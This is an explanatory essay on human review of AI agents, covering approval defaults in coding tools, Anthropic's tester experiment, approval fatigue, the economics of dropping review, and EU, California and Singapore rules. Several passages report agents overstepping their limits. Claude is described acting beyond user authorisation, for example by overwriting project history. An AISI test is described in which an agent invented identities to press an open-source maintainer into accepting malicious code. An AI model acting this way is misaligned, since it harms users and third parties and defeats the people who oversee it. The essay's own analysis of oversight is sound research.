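Tools that work on business data offer similar choices. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists three settings for an agent that can query and change a company's data: one that asks for approval, one that decides automatically and is still in preview, and one that bypasses approval. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* leaves automatic approval of changes off by default. If a user turns it on, deploying and deleting still require approval unless the user changes the setting for that tool. These pages don't show which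 settings customers choose. For everyday office work, the October change to the Claude apps matters more because it changes the default.

The suppliers' choices have been correlated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all replaced some human approval with a second model, and all gave the same reason, that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic and Cursor then made the replacement their default. Microsoft still asks for a person's approval by default, and every one of these tools can be set to require it. Rivalry has therefore preserved the option of human approval, as the argument for persistence predicts, but defaults have begun to shift away from it.

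### What people catch when they do check

People who approve 97% of requests may still be checking carefully, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and Cursor's about 96%. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, somebody has to slip in a request that should be refused.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers took part in a coding study in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

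The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
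| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught 937 commands and missed 116. Testers caught six of the ones it missed, so letting either a tester or the check stop a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That is less than one might expect even from inattentive people. If the testers had refused 13.6% of the commands that the check missed, they would have caught about 16. They caught six, so the commands that the check missed were probably also harder for people to spot. A second reviewer is most useful when it notices different things from the first, and whether it does is also the main question about using one AI model to check another.

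The result also depends on whether a person can overrule the check, as users can with Microsoft's Assisted permissions. The testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that the check blocked. If people overruled the check at the same rate, the combined system would stop only 137 dangerous commands, fewer than the testers stopped by themselves. People should do better than the testers did, because they know that the model has not cleared these requests and have much more time to think about each one, with three questions per 10,000 actions instead of 720. But Anthropic's experiment did not test people in that position.

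Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The check's rate did not change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of the difference may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far to trust the seller's test

Anthropic reported these results itself, and it sells the product that did well. It also says that auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. These are reasons to want an independent group to repeat the experiment, especially with dangerous commands that Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic's post does not give the number of different commands it used, and a few obvious ones repeated across many sessions would be a much narrower test than 1,053 different ones.

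The testers also had little to lose. They were not working on their own code, and a bad approval would not have deleted their work or lost them a customer. A programmer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of a client's data has a reason to look and knows enough to see the danger. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a tired employee would be. For people to match the check, real stakes would have to raise their catch rate more than sixfold.

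For an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user had authorised. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of these cases, or about nine. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions at the time, so people do stop some dangerous actions when working on their own projects. But the cases cannot show how many such actions people miss, because the set excludes any that nobody noticed.

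In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt should catch this type of error, because users know best what they meant. Anthropic accepted that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

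A reviewer also has to let harmless commands through, because a check that blocked everything would score 100% in the tester experiment and be useless. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its good results did not come from blocking nearly everything.

Data from real use fits the experiment, but it is weaker evidence. In May and June 2026, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if Anthropic's systems flagged more trivial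 problems in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

On this evidence, people who click through a stream of prompts catch few dangerous commands, and a good automated check catches far more. We can conclude much less from it about experts who review a few important actions in systems they know well. Most arguments for keeping a human in the loop are about such experts, but most of the approvals that suppliers are now removing came from people clicking through prompts.

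### Why people stop noticing

The decline over long sessions has several causes, which call for different remedies. After 200 correct invoices, a clerk who approves an agent's payments may stop reading the details because of approval fatigue. Even if she stays alert and notices that the bank account on invoice 201 has changed, she might pay anyway out of automation bias, because the agent has marked the invoice as safe. Mitchell and colleagues add anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The clerk is more likely to agree with the agent if she sees its recommendation before forming her own view.

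Moving people from in the loop to on the loop spares them the stream of prompts, but they must then stay alert while almost nothing happens, which people do poorly. A clerk who only watches payments go out may wait weeks for the one she needs to notice. Because she no longer handles the invoices, she also loses what psychologists call situation awareness, a current understanding of what is happening. When an alarm sounds, she first has to work out which supplier is involved, what the agent has already paid and what it was trying to do.

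Skill loss is slower. Mitchell and colleagues recount how Lisanne Bainbridge described it in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state. Yet designers rely on her for the rare cases the machine cannot handle, which are often the hardest. For example, a clerk who has not matched an invoice to an order for three years is expected to recognise a clever forgery that the agent missed.

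A one-session experiment cannot detect skill loss, and neither can a few months of usage data. But skill loss could still change how we read the figures on experienced users. Today's experienced programmers mostly learned to program before agents did much of the work, and they may know when to interrupt because of that training. People who learn the job alongside agents may never acquire the same judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying on AI while learning a task holds back the reasoning skills it requires. Much of the evidence they review comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbots, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

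Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop between tired reviewers and the models they review. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign of good work when they train or evaluate a model. An alert reviewer may reject a confident but thin summary that a tired one would approve. If the developer gives approvals from tired and alert reviewers equal weight, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. A developer can cause this unintentionally by rewarding approval and assuming it means somebody checked.

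### What might keep reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies, most of them from research on automation and on how people use computers. Several would be easy to apply in the accounts office:

- The clerk records whether she would pay an invoice before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent groups related payments, so that she reviews one meaningful batch instead of 40 separate prompts.
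- Her manager plants a few false invoices, and gives her a break or more training if she misses them.
- She processes some invoices without the agent each month, to keep her skill.
- Someone who gains nothing from fast payment does the reviewing.

An employer who routinely plants false invoices is using the same method as Anthropic's experiment. This gives direct evidence of whether oversight is effective or nominal, which an approval rate cannot do. But the employer has to test staff without telling them when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Once people know what the employer measures, they may learn to spot the planted cases without getting better at finding real ones.

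Their list also includes automated checks, as a supplement to human review for matters that need no judgement, such as confirming that an account number matches the one on file. The new coding defaults go further, because the model also judges what the user meant, and in most cases no person reviews the action afterwards. A supplier that used automated checks as a supplement would leave routine matters to them and have people review questions of intent, where Anthropic found its own check to be weakest.

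Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The usage data suggest that people are adapting, but mainly by approving actions automatically and interrupting when they want a change. That may be sensible for code they can test and undo, but it does not make them better at judging a single irreversible action.

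Better explanations from the agent would help a clerk who wants to investigate, but they would also give her more to read, and a fluent explanation that is wrong can increase automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want changes to the work as well as to the screen, including breaks, rotation and separate roles. They ask other researchers to test these measures on people who oversee agents. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, and the measures all take up working time, so an employer has to want effective oversight enough to pay for it.

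### A maintainer who refused

People sometimes stop an agent when it matters. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran cyber security exercises with agents from several developers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet that was directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

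AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the case does not show how the same models behave in ordinary use. AISI could not yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

The maintainer was in a much better position than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Judging strangers' proposals is a maintainer's normal job. The change could not enter the project without approval, so the maintainer could stop it by doing nothing. The maintainer also had not asked for the work and had no task of their own waiting on the answer. The agent's own operators had set the task, so they lacked this distance from it, and they were not approving the agent's steps.

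We can't estimate a success rate from a single refusal, and other maintainers might have accepted the change. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

AISI's own staff were on the loop and could have intervened at any time. The behaviour began on 25 July, but they did not know about it until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

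## What human review costs, and what a rival gains by dropping it

A company that pays people to check an agent's work gains from a check when the check prevents more loss than it costs. For a single action, the condition is

p × d × L > r.

Here *p* is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, *d* is the share of such errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss the company itself bears when an error gets through, and *r* is the cost of the review, including the cost of waiting for it.

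### Better models remove review from cheap errors first

Suppose that 2% of an agent's payments contain a harmful error, that the clerk catches half of them, and that each error she misses costs the company $1,000. Checking one payment is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the same check is worth only $2.50. A check that costs $5 is then no longer worth doing, even though the clerk still catches half the errors. But for a payment large enough that an error would cost $10,000, the check is worth $25 even with the better model.

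With an error rate of 0.5%, a $5 check pays for itself only when an error would cost more than $2,000. If the error rate falls another tenfold, that threshold rises to $20,000. As models improve, review is therefore worth paying for only when the stakes are larger. The total amount of review might not shrink, because companies may give more reliable agents larger decisions, so that the cost of an error (*L*) rises while the error rate (*p*) falls.

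An automated check makes human review less valuable, just as a better model does. Anthropic's check caught 89% of errors in its test. If a check that accurate screens the payments first, the error rate in what reaches the clerk falls from 2% to 0.22%. Her review is then worth $1.10 instead of $10, even if she still catches half of the remaining errors.

The condition also affects how carefully people check. Suppose the clerk costs $40 an hour. A four-second glance at a payment costs about 4 cents and catches 5% of errors, while a five-minute check costs $3.33 and catches 60%. If 2% of payments are wrong and each error costs $1,000, the full check prevents an average of $12 in losses per payment, so the company should pay for it. If only 0.5% are wrong, the full check prevents $3.00, which is less than it costs, but the glance prevents 25 cents and is still worth paying for. A company that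 followed this arithmetic would keep the clerk but have her only glance at each payment, and she would catch 5% of errors instead of 60%.

Few companies can properly calculate what human review is worth, because they don't know how often the model makes errors (*p*) or how often the reviewer catches them (*d*). An employer can't work out either number from a clerk's approval rate unless it also plants false invoices to see how many she catches.

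In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of doing a task with AI keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but that human time limits how far the cost of a human check can fall. In their model, a check costs the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the result to become clear, divided by her experience. They say chatbots, image generators and coding assistants spread first because anyone can judge a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. A long project with a distant outcome is much harder to judge. As agents move to such projects, *r* may rise while *p* falls, and both changes weaken the case for review.

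Catalini and colleagues conclude that today's arrangement, with a human in the loop, is unstable. This result depends on the cost of checking work falling more slowly than the cost of doing it. They name three things that could counter the danger. The first is tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. A simple example is a screen that puts the old bank account number beside the new one, which both lowers *r* and raises *d*. The other two are AI-driven practice that trains human experts faster, and agents that fall back on cautious behaviour when people can no longer check them.

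### The speed handicap

The delay caused by human review matters more as AI gets faster. Suppose a job used to take nine hours of work and one hour of review. If AI does the work ten times faster, the work takes 54 minutes, but the review still takes an hour. A company that keeps the review needs 114 minutes, while a rival that drops it needs 54 and is 2.1 times as fast. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the times fall to about 65 minutes and 5.4 minutes, and the rival is 12 times as fast.

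In general, if review takes a tenth of the original time and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the rival's lead is

(0.9/k + 0.1) ÷ (0.9/k) = 1 + k/9.

A company that keeps human review can never work more than ten times as fast as it did originally, however good its AI becomes, because the hour of review remains. A rival that drops review has no such cap, so its lead can grow without limit.

These figures describe how long one job takes. A company that keeps human review can still finish as many jobs as its rival by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel, which raises its wage bill but avoids losing output. Extra reviewers don't remove the hour that each job spends waiting, though. That hour matters a great deal in an auction, or when an agent needs 20 approvals in a row, and very little when the customer doesn't need the result for several days.

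If a company does not hire more reviewers, the wait can become much longer than an hour. In *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on code review, the programmer Ronacher (2026) argues that when work arrives faster than people can check it, the backlog keeps growing, and allowing a longer queue only delays the overflow. His example is OpenClaw, a software project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Many changes in such a queue go out of date before anyone reads them. One remedy is to slow the input, as in another project he describes, Pi, which automatically closes proposals from people who are not already trusted.

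Companies can also review less without giving up review:

- With sampling, a person checks a random share of the jobs. A 10% sample reduces the average review time per job from 60 minutes to six.
- With batching, a person checks similar jobs together. If ten jobs take two hours to review as a batch instead of ten hours separately, each needs 12 minutes of the reviewer's time.
- With risk-based review, a person checks only the jobs in which an error is likely or expensive.

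The table shows how far this reduces the rival's average lead.

| Share of jobs that a person reviews | Rival's lead if AI is 10 times faster | Rival's lead if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 2.1 times | 12.1 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 1.06 times | 1.6 times |

Reviewing the batch in the example takes as much of the reviewer's time as checking a 20% sample, but batching reduces labour more than delay, since the first finished job has to wait for the other nine. Checking only a random sample loses most of the direct protection. If people check 5% of payments, they never see 95% of the errors, though the sample still lets the company estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

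Risk-based review works better when people can tell in advance which cases are dangerous. If 5% of payments account for 80% of the expected loss, checking only those keeps most of the protection and leaves the rival, at 100 times the speed, only 1.6 times as fast. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recommends this approach to banks in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would choose cases by their effect on the customer, the value at risk, how easily the bank can reverse the action, and how uncertain it is. For example, a person might need to review a large transfer to a new counterparty but not the collection of documents within tight permissions.

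Such a rule is predictable, so a fraudster who learns that review starts at €10,000 can send an invoice for €9,900. A company that reviews by risk therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases the rule skips.

The handicap also shrinks if something else in the job is slow. Suppose four of the original ten hours are spent waiting for a delivery, five on work that AI does 100 times faster, and one on review. The rival that drops review is then only about 1.25 times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to Lee's factory example, where a week of review hardly changes an opening date years away.

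### A company that had to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

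The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company dealt with this mainly by moving review to automated tools.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
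| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

These shares, combined with the growth in volume, imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, so human review covered a smaller share of changes even though people did more of it.

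Much of the extra human review was also thin. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully, so we can't assume that all the silent approvals were nominal. But the pattern matches what the review condition predicts when careful checks become too expensive and quick ones are still worthwhile.

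Careful human review also did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, according to He and colleagues.

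As Catalini and colleagues would expect, the company ran short of people's attention rather than money for AI. It set no limit on the use of its coding tools, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, when it should have risen if weaker review had let through many more serious mistakes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The steady merge rate is less reassuring, because a lenient or automated reviewer may approve changes that a careful person would reject.

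He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and the long-term cost of maintaining the code. Under the review condition, the company may have been right to drop many of these checks, because a fault that engineers can notice and undo within a day has a low *L*. But the data would look the same for some years if the unreviewed code contained security flaws that nobody had yet found.

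Other evidence is less favourable. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, which found that organisations that used more AI delivered more software, but less stably. The study did not assign organisations to use AI, so the instability may have other causes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined open-source projects before and after they gained access to GitHub's Copilot. The projects produced more code, and the less active contributors became more active, but experienced developers had to check and maintain the code, which left them less time for their own work.

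The study of the 2× company also doesn't show how much a rival gains by dropping review. It compared each developer's output before and after they started to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change at the time. Its main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. That effect includes the move to automated review, which was part of how the company adopted AI. A company that used the same tools but kept full human review might have gained less, but nobody observed one.

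### Much more code, few more releases

A rival gains from dropping review only if review was holding it back. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure where the speed gains from AI appear. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

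They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task by themselves. Together these raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

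Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost before release. As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the economists did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The better comparison for the 30% is the 140% rise in commits from the two other kinds of tool. The loss is still large. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%.

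Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which code and later human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage in which code *C* and human effort *H* count equally, their type of model gives

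output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort has not changed. As with the speed handicap, a fixed human step limits what faster machines can achieve.

The human effort in the equation includes testing a product, deciding what belongs in it and preparing it for launch, as well as reviewing code. Under the equation, removing the human step seems to bring a large gain, but a company that stopped reviewing code would still have to do the other work.

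Customers also limit what a developer gains by dropping review. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products rose, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new products failed to find even a modest audience. The additional products may have been poor, or people may need time to discover them. In either case, a developer who skipped review to publish sooner would so far have gained little.

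The pressure to drop human review may be stronger in other fields than in software. A bank that approves a loan in a minute may win a customer who would otherwise have waited a day for a competitor, and it doesn't have to go through an app store to reach that customer.

### What oversight costs a bank

The clearest estimate of the financial cost of review also comes from banking. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which uses AI prices from July 2026, puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models, account for only 20 to 25%. Specialists in risk and bank operations, whose time is expensive, do much of the oversight.

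Taken literally, the estimate means a bank would cut this agent's variable costs by about three-quarters if it dropped all oversight. That is a strong incentive, and it will grow if AI prices fall faster than salaries. But the estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the engineers who maintain the agent, and tokens make up a larger share of the cost of work such as writing code. The estimate is also McKinsey's own analysis, and the consultancy does not publish the data behind it.

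The saving from dropping human review looks smaller beside what the bank has already saved by using agents. In another example, McKinsey estimates that opening an account costs $50 to $150 with the old process and $10 to $30 with agents, including the people who oversee them. At the midpoints of those ranges, the bank saves $80 per customer and still has oversight. Even if dropping that oversight removed three-quarters of the remaining $20, the bank would save only another $15, and it would then pay for every error its specialists used to catch.

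In account opening, McKinsey expects those specialists to review only 10 to 20% of the agents' runs. It advises companies to redesign their processes so that fewer cases need a person, and says oversight of predictable tasks may become less necessary as agents become more reliable. McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* describes a future in which banks run about 20 agents for each human worker and cut costs by 15 to 20%. One person could not follow 20 agents action by action, so most people would have to be on or over the loop.

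American Banker's *Agentic AI is poised to shake up banking* reports that agents could lower banks' operating costs by 20% or more, but that McKinsey expects banks to lose most of that gain to competition. If all banks automate and cut their prices, the savings go to customers, and banks no longer have unusually high profits to pay for extra review. A $15 difference that a bank would hardly notice today could then be most of its margin on an account.

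### How people left the single share trade

Share trading shows what can happen when human review makes a firm far slower than its rivals. People used to agree each trade, but programs now place and match orders in fractions of a second. If review takes a tenth of the time a whole trade used to take, and a machine does the rest 10,000 times faster, a firm without review is more than 1,100 times as fast as one with it. A trader who had to approve every order could not compete for prices that last a few milliseconds.

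The Flash Crash of 2010 made the risk of this arrangement obvious. As Catalini and colleagues summarise it, trading algorithms reacted to one another and to a single large sell order, and within minutes the American share market had almost no buyers. The programs could cause a crash together even if each followed its own rules and no firm made a reckless decision, so a person checking one firm's orders might have approved them all.

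American regulators responded by requiring pauses in the trading of an individual stock when its price moves too far within a few minutes. They also required brokers to put automatic limits on the orders they send to an exchange. People now set the limits in advance, which puts them over the loop, but they did not go back to approving trades. A pause gives them a few minutes to find out what is happening.

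The pause withstands competition because it applies to every firm. In the speed calculation, a firm that waits alone falls behind, but if all firms wait the same five minutes, none gains a lead. Such a pause is easy to enforce in share trading because orders pass through exchanges, which can refuse them. Companies that use AI agents to write software or answer customers have no shared system that can block their agents' actions, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove a pause that its developer built in.

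Trading is therefore a good precedent for people losing control of individual decisions while still controlling the limits. It is a weaker precedent for people setting new limits in time, because the limits in trading came after a failure that was sudden, public and measurable in prices. An error that spreads slowly through thousands of companies' software might not provoke a response until much later.

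### When rivalry removes review, and when it protects it

The *L* in the review condition is the company's own loss, which can be far smaller than the harm. Suppose an error does $10,000 of damage, an agent makes one in 0.5% of cases, and a reviewer would catch half of them at a cost of $5 per case. Each review then prevents $25 of damage on average, so a company that bears all the damage will keep the reviewer. If other people bear nine-tenths of it, a review saves the company only $2.50, which is less than the review costs, so the company will drop the reviewer.

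Damage that is hard to trace has the same effect. If there is a 30% chance that anyone connects the error to the company, the expected loss is $3,000 and the review is worth $7.50, which still covers its cost. If the loss also arrives five years later and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the review's value falls to about $4.66. That is less than the review costs, so the company drops it, even though the harm is just as large.

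Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to make this choice, and to leave the remaining risk to everyone else. They measure the result as

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A,

where *A* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share that people can afford to verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. For example, if agents take a million actions, people verify 40% of them and τ is 0.99, then about 6,000 unverified actions go against what people wanted. If the agents' work doubles and people verify no more than before, the number rises to 16,000. The work has grown twofold and the hidden damage more than two and a half times.

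Their examples suggest where this is most likely. One is software that passes every test but has a flaw that stays hidden until a particular event triggers it. Another is a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. They also cite Zillow, the American property company, whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow bore much of that loss itself, so bearing the loss isn't enough to make a company keep human review if the error stays hidden while it grows.

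In these conditions, competition adds to the pressure to drop human review. A company that pays $5 for a review worth only $2.50 to it has higher costs than a competitor that skips the review, and its customers see only the higher price. Its managers may prefer careful work, but they can pay for it only as long as the company has profits to spare.

Rivalry favors keeping human review when customers can see failures and leave. Suppose an error costs the company $1,000 in refunds and also creates a 25% chance of losing a customer worth $20,000 in future profit. The expected loss is then $6,000. At the same error and catch rates, a review is worth $15 instead of $2.50, so the company keeps the reviewer at $5 per review. A monopoly would not face the additional loss, because its customers have nowhere else to go. In this case, the company keeps the reviewer because rivals exist, which is the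 best economic support for the claim that competition will keep people in the loop.

Catalini and colleagues also expect some companies to compete on trust, by checking agents' work well enough to guarantee it and pay for failures. Liability rules can encourage this by making companies pay for part of the damage they cause. A guarantee is more informative than a promise that a human is in the loop, since a company that only pretends to check will have to pay out more often. But a company can offer a guarantee without human reviewers, and it has a strong incentive to do so if automated checks catch as many errors for less money.

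Ronacher thinks that a person will remain the bottleneck for as long as that person is accountable for what a machine produces. But he sees how accountability could shift, as it did in the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory, which replaced the cloth. A software company could similarly stop holding any engineer responsible for a particular change, and treat failures as a cost of doing business. That is tolerable when customers can recognise a failure and respond, by returning bad cloth or by moving their account after a wrong transfer. But an applicant whom an agent wrongly refuses a loan may never learn of the mistake, and the bank loses little by leaving her case unreviewed.

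## Laws and liability that require a human decision

The law may require a bank to review a refused loan even if the bank gains little from doing so. If the law applies to every bank in the market, complying doesn't put the bank at a disadvantage to its rivals, just as a pause in share trading gives no firm a lead because every firm has to wait.

A law requiring human review works only if companies comply. Suppose a review costs $5 and prevents $2.50 of the company's own losses. A company that skips a million reviews a year saves a net $2.5 million. If the fine is $10 million, skipping pays unless the chance of getting caught that year is at least 25%. If a regulator inspects each company once every 20 years, the chance of getting caught in a given year is about 5%.

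Nominal compliance can be cheaper still, and it is legal. If a rule requires only that a person approve each decision, a company can have the clerk approve a million decisions for about $40,000 if she glances at each for four seconds, or for $3.3 million if she checks each for five minutes. Competition then pushes every company towards the cheaper option.

A rule also applies to only some competitors. The EU's AI Act covers foreign suppliers that sell high-risk systems in the EU. That protects a careful European supplier from less careful rivals within the EU market, but not when they compete for customers in Brazil.

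### What European law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

A person on the loop can meet these requirements, because the article does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

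Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a clerk who knows about the bias may still have only four seconds to check each payment.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives a standards committee time to specify how developers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Enforcement also depends on each member state setting up its own authority. An agent that pays suppliers or edits code would normally fall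 outside the high-risk category.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In those cases a human decides only after the automated decision has been made, and only for people who ask.

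Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could argue that one click by an employee takes a decision outside it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

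### Firing by software in California

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and if they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision.

When software recommends that a warehouse dismiss a worker for low productivity, a manager must check the recommendation against the underlying data or other information, such as the worker's personnel file or witness interviews. If she can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must also receive a written notice with a contact for more information, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions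 For the Workplace*.

This is a more specific task than clicking "approve", but the act does not define "primarily", so employers may claim they relied on the software only a little. A manager may also use the same data as the software. If the warehouse's scanner failed to record half the worker's parcels, the manager will probably repeat the software's mistake. Interviewing a witness would be a better check because it could reveal the broken scanner.

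The act is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his objection that the earlier version imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors are responsible for enforcing the new act, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

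### Agents in finance

In finance, regulators have mostly asked companies to decide for themselves when an agent needs a person's approval. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for financial agents. It covers what an agent may do, how a company assesses each proposed action before it happens, and what records the company keeps. Banks are not required to follow it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

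SAFR is also based on the view that people cannot review everything. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes agents that act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention". Automated limits therefore handle most actions, including payments and trading orders, and some cases go to a person.

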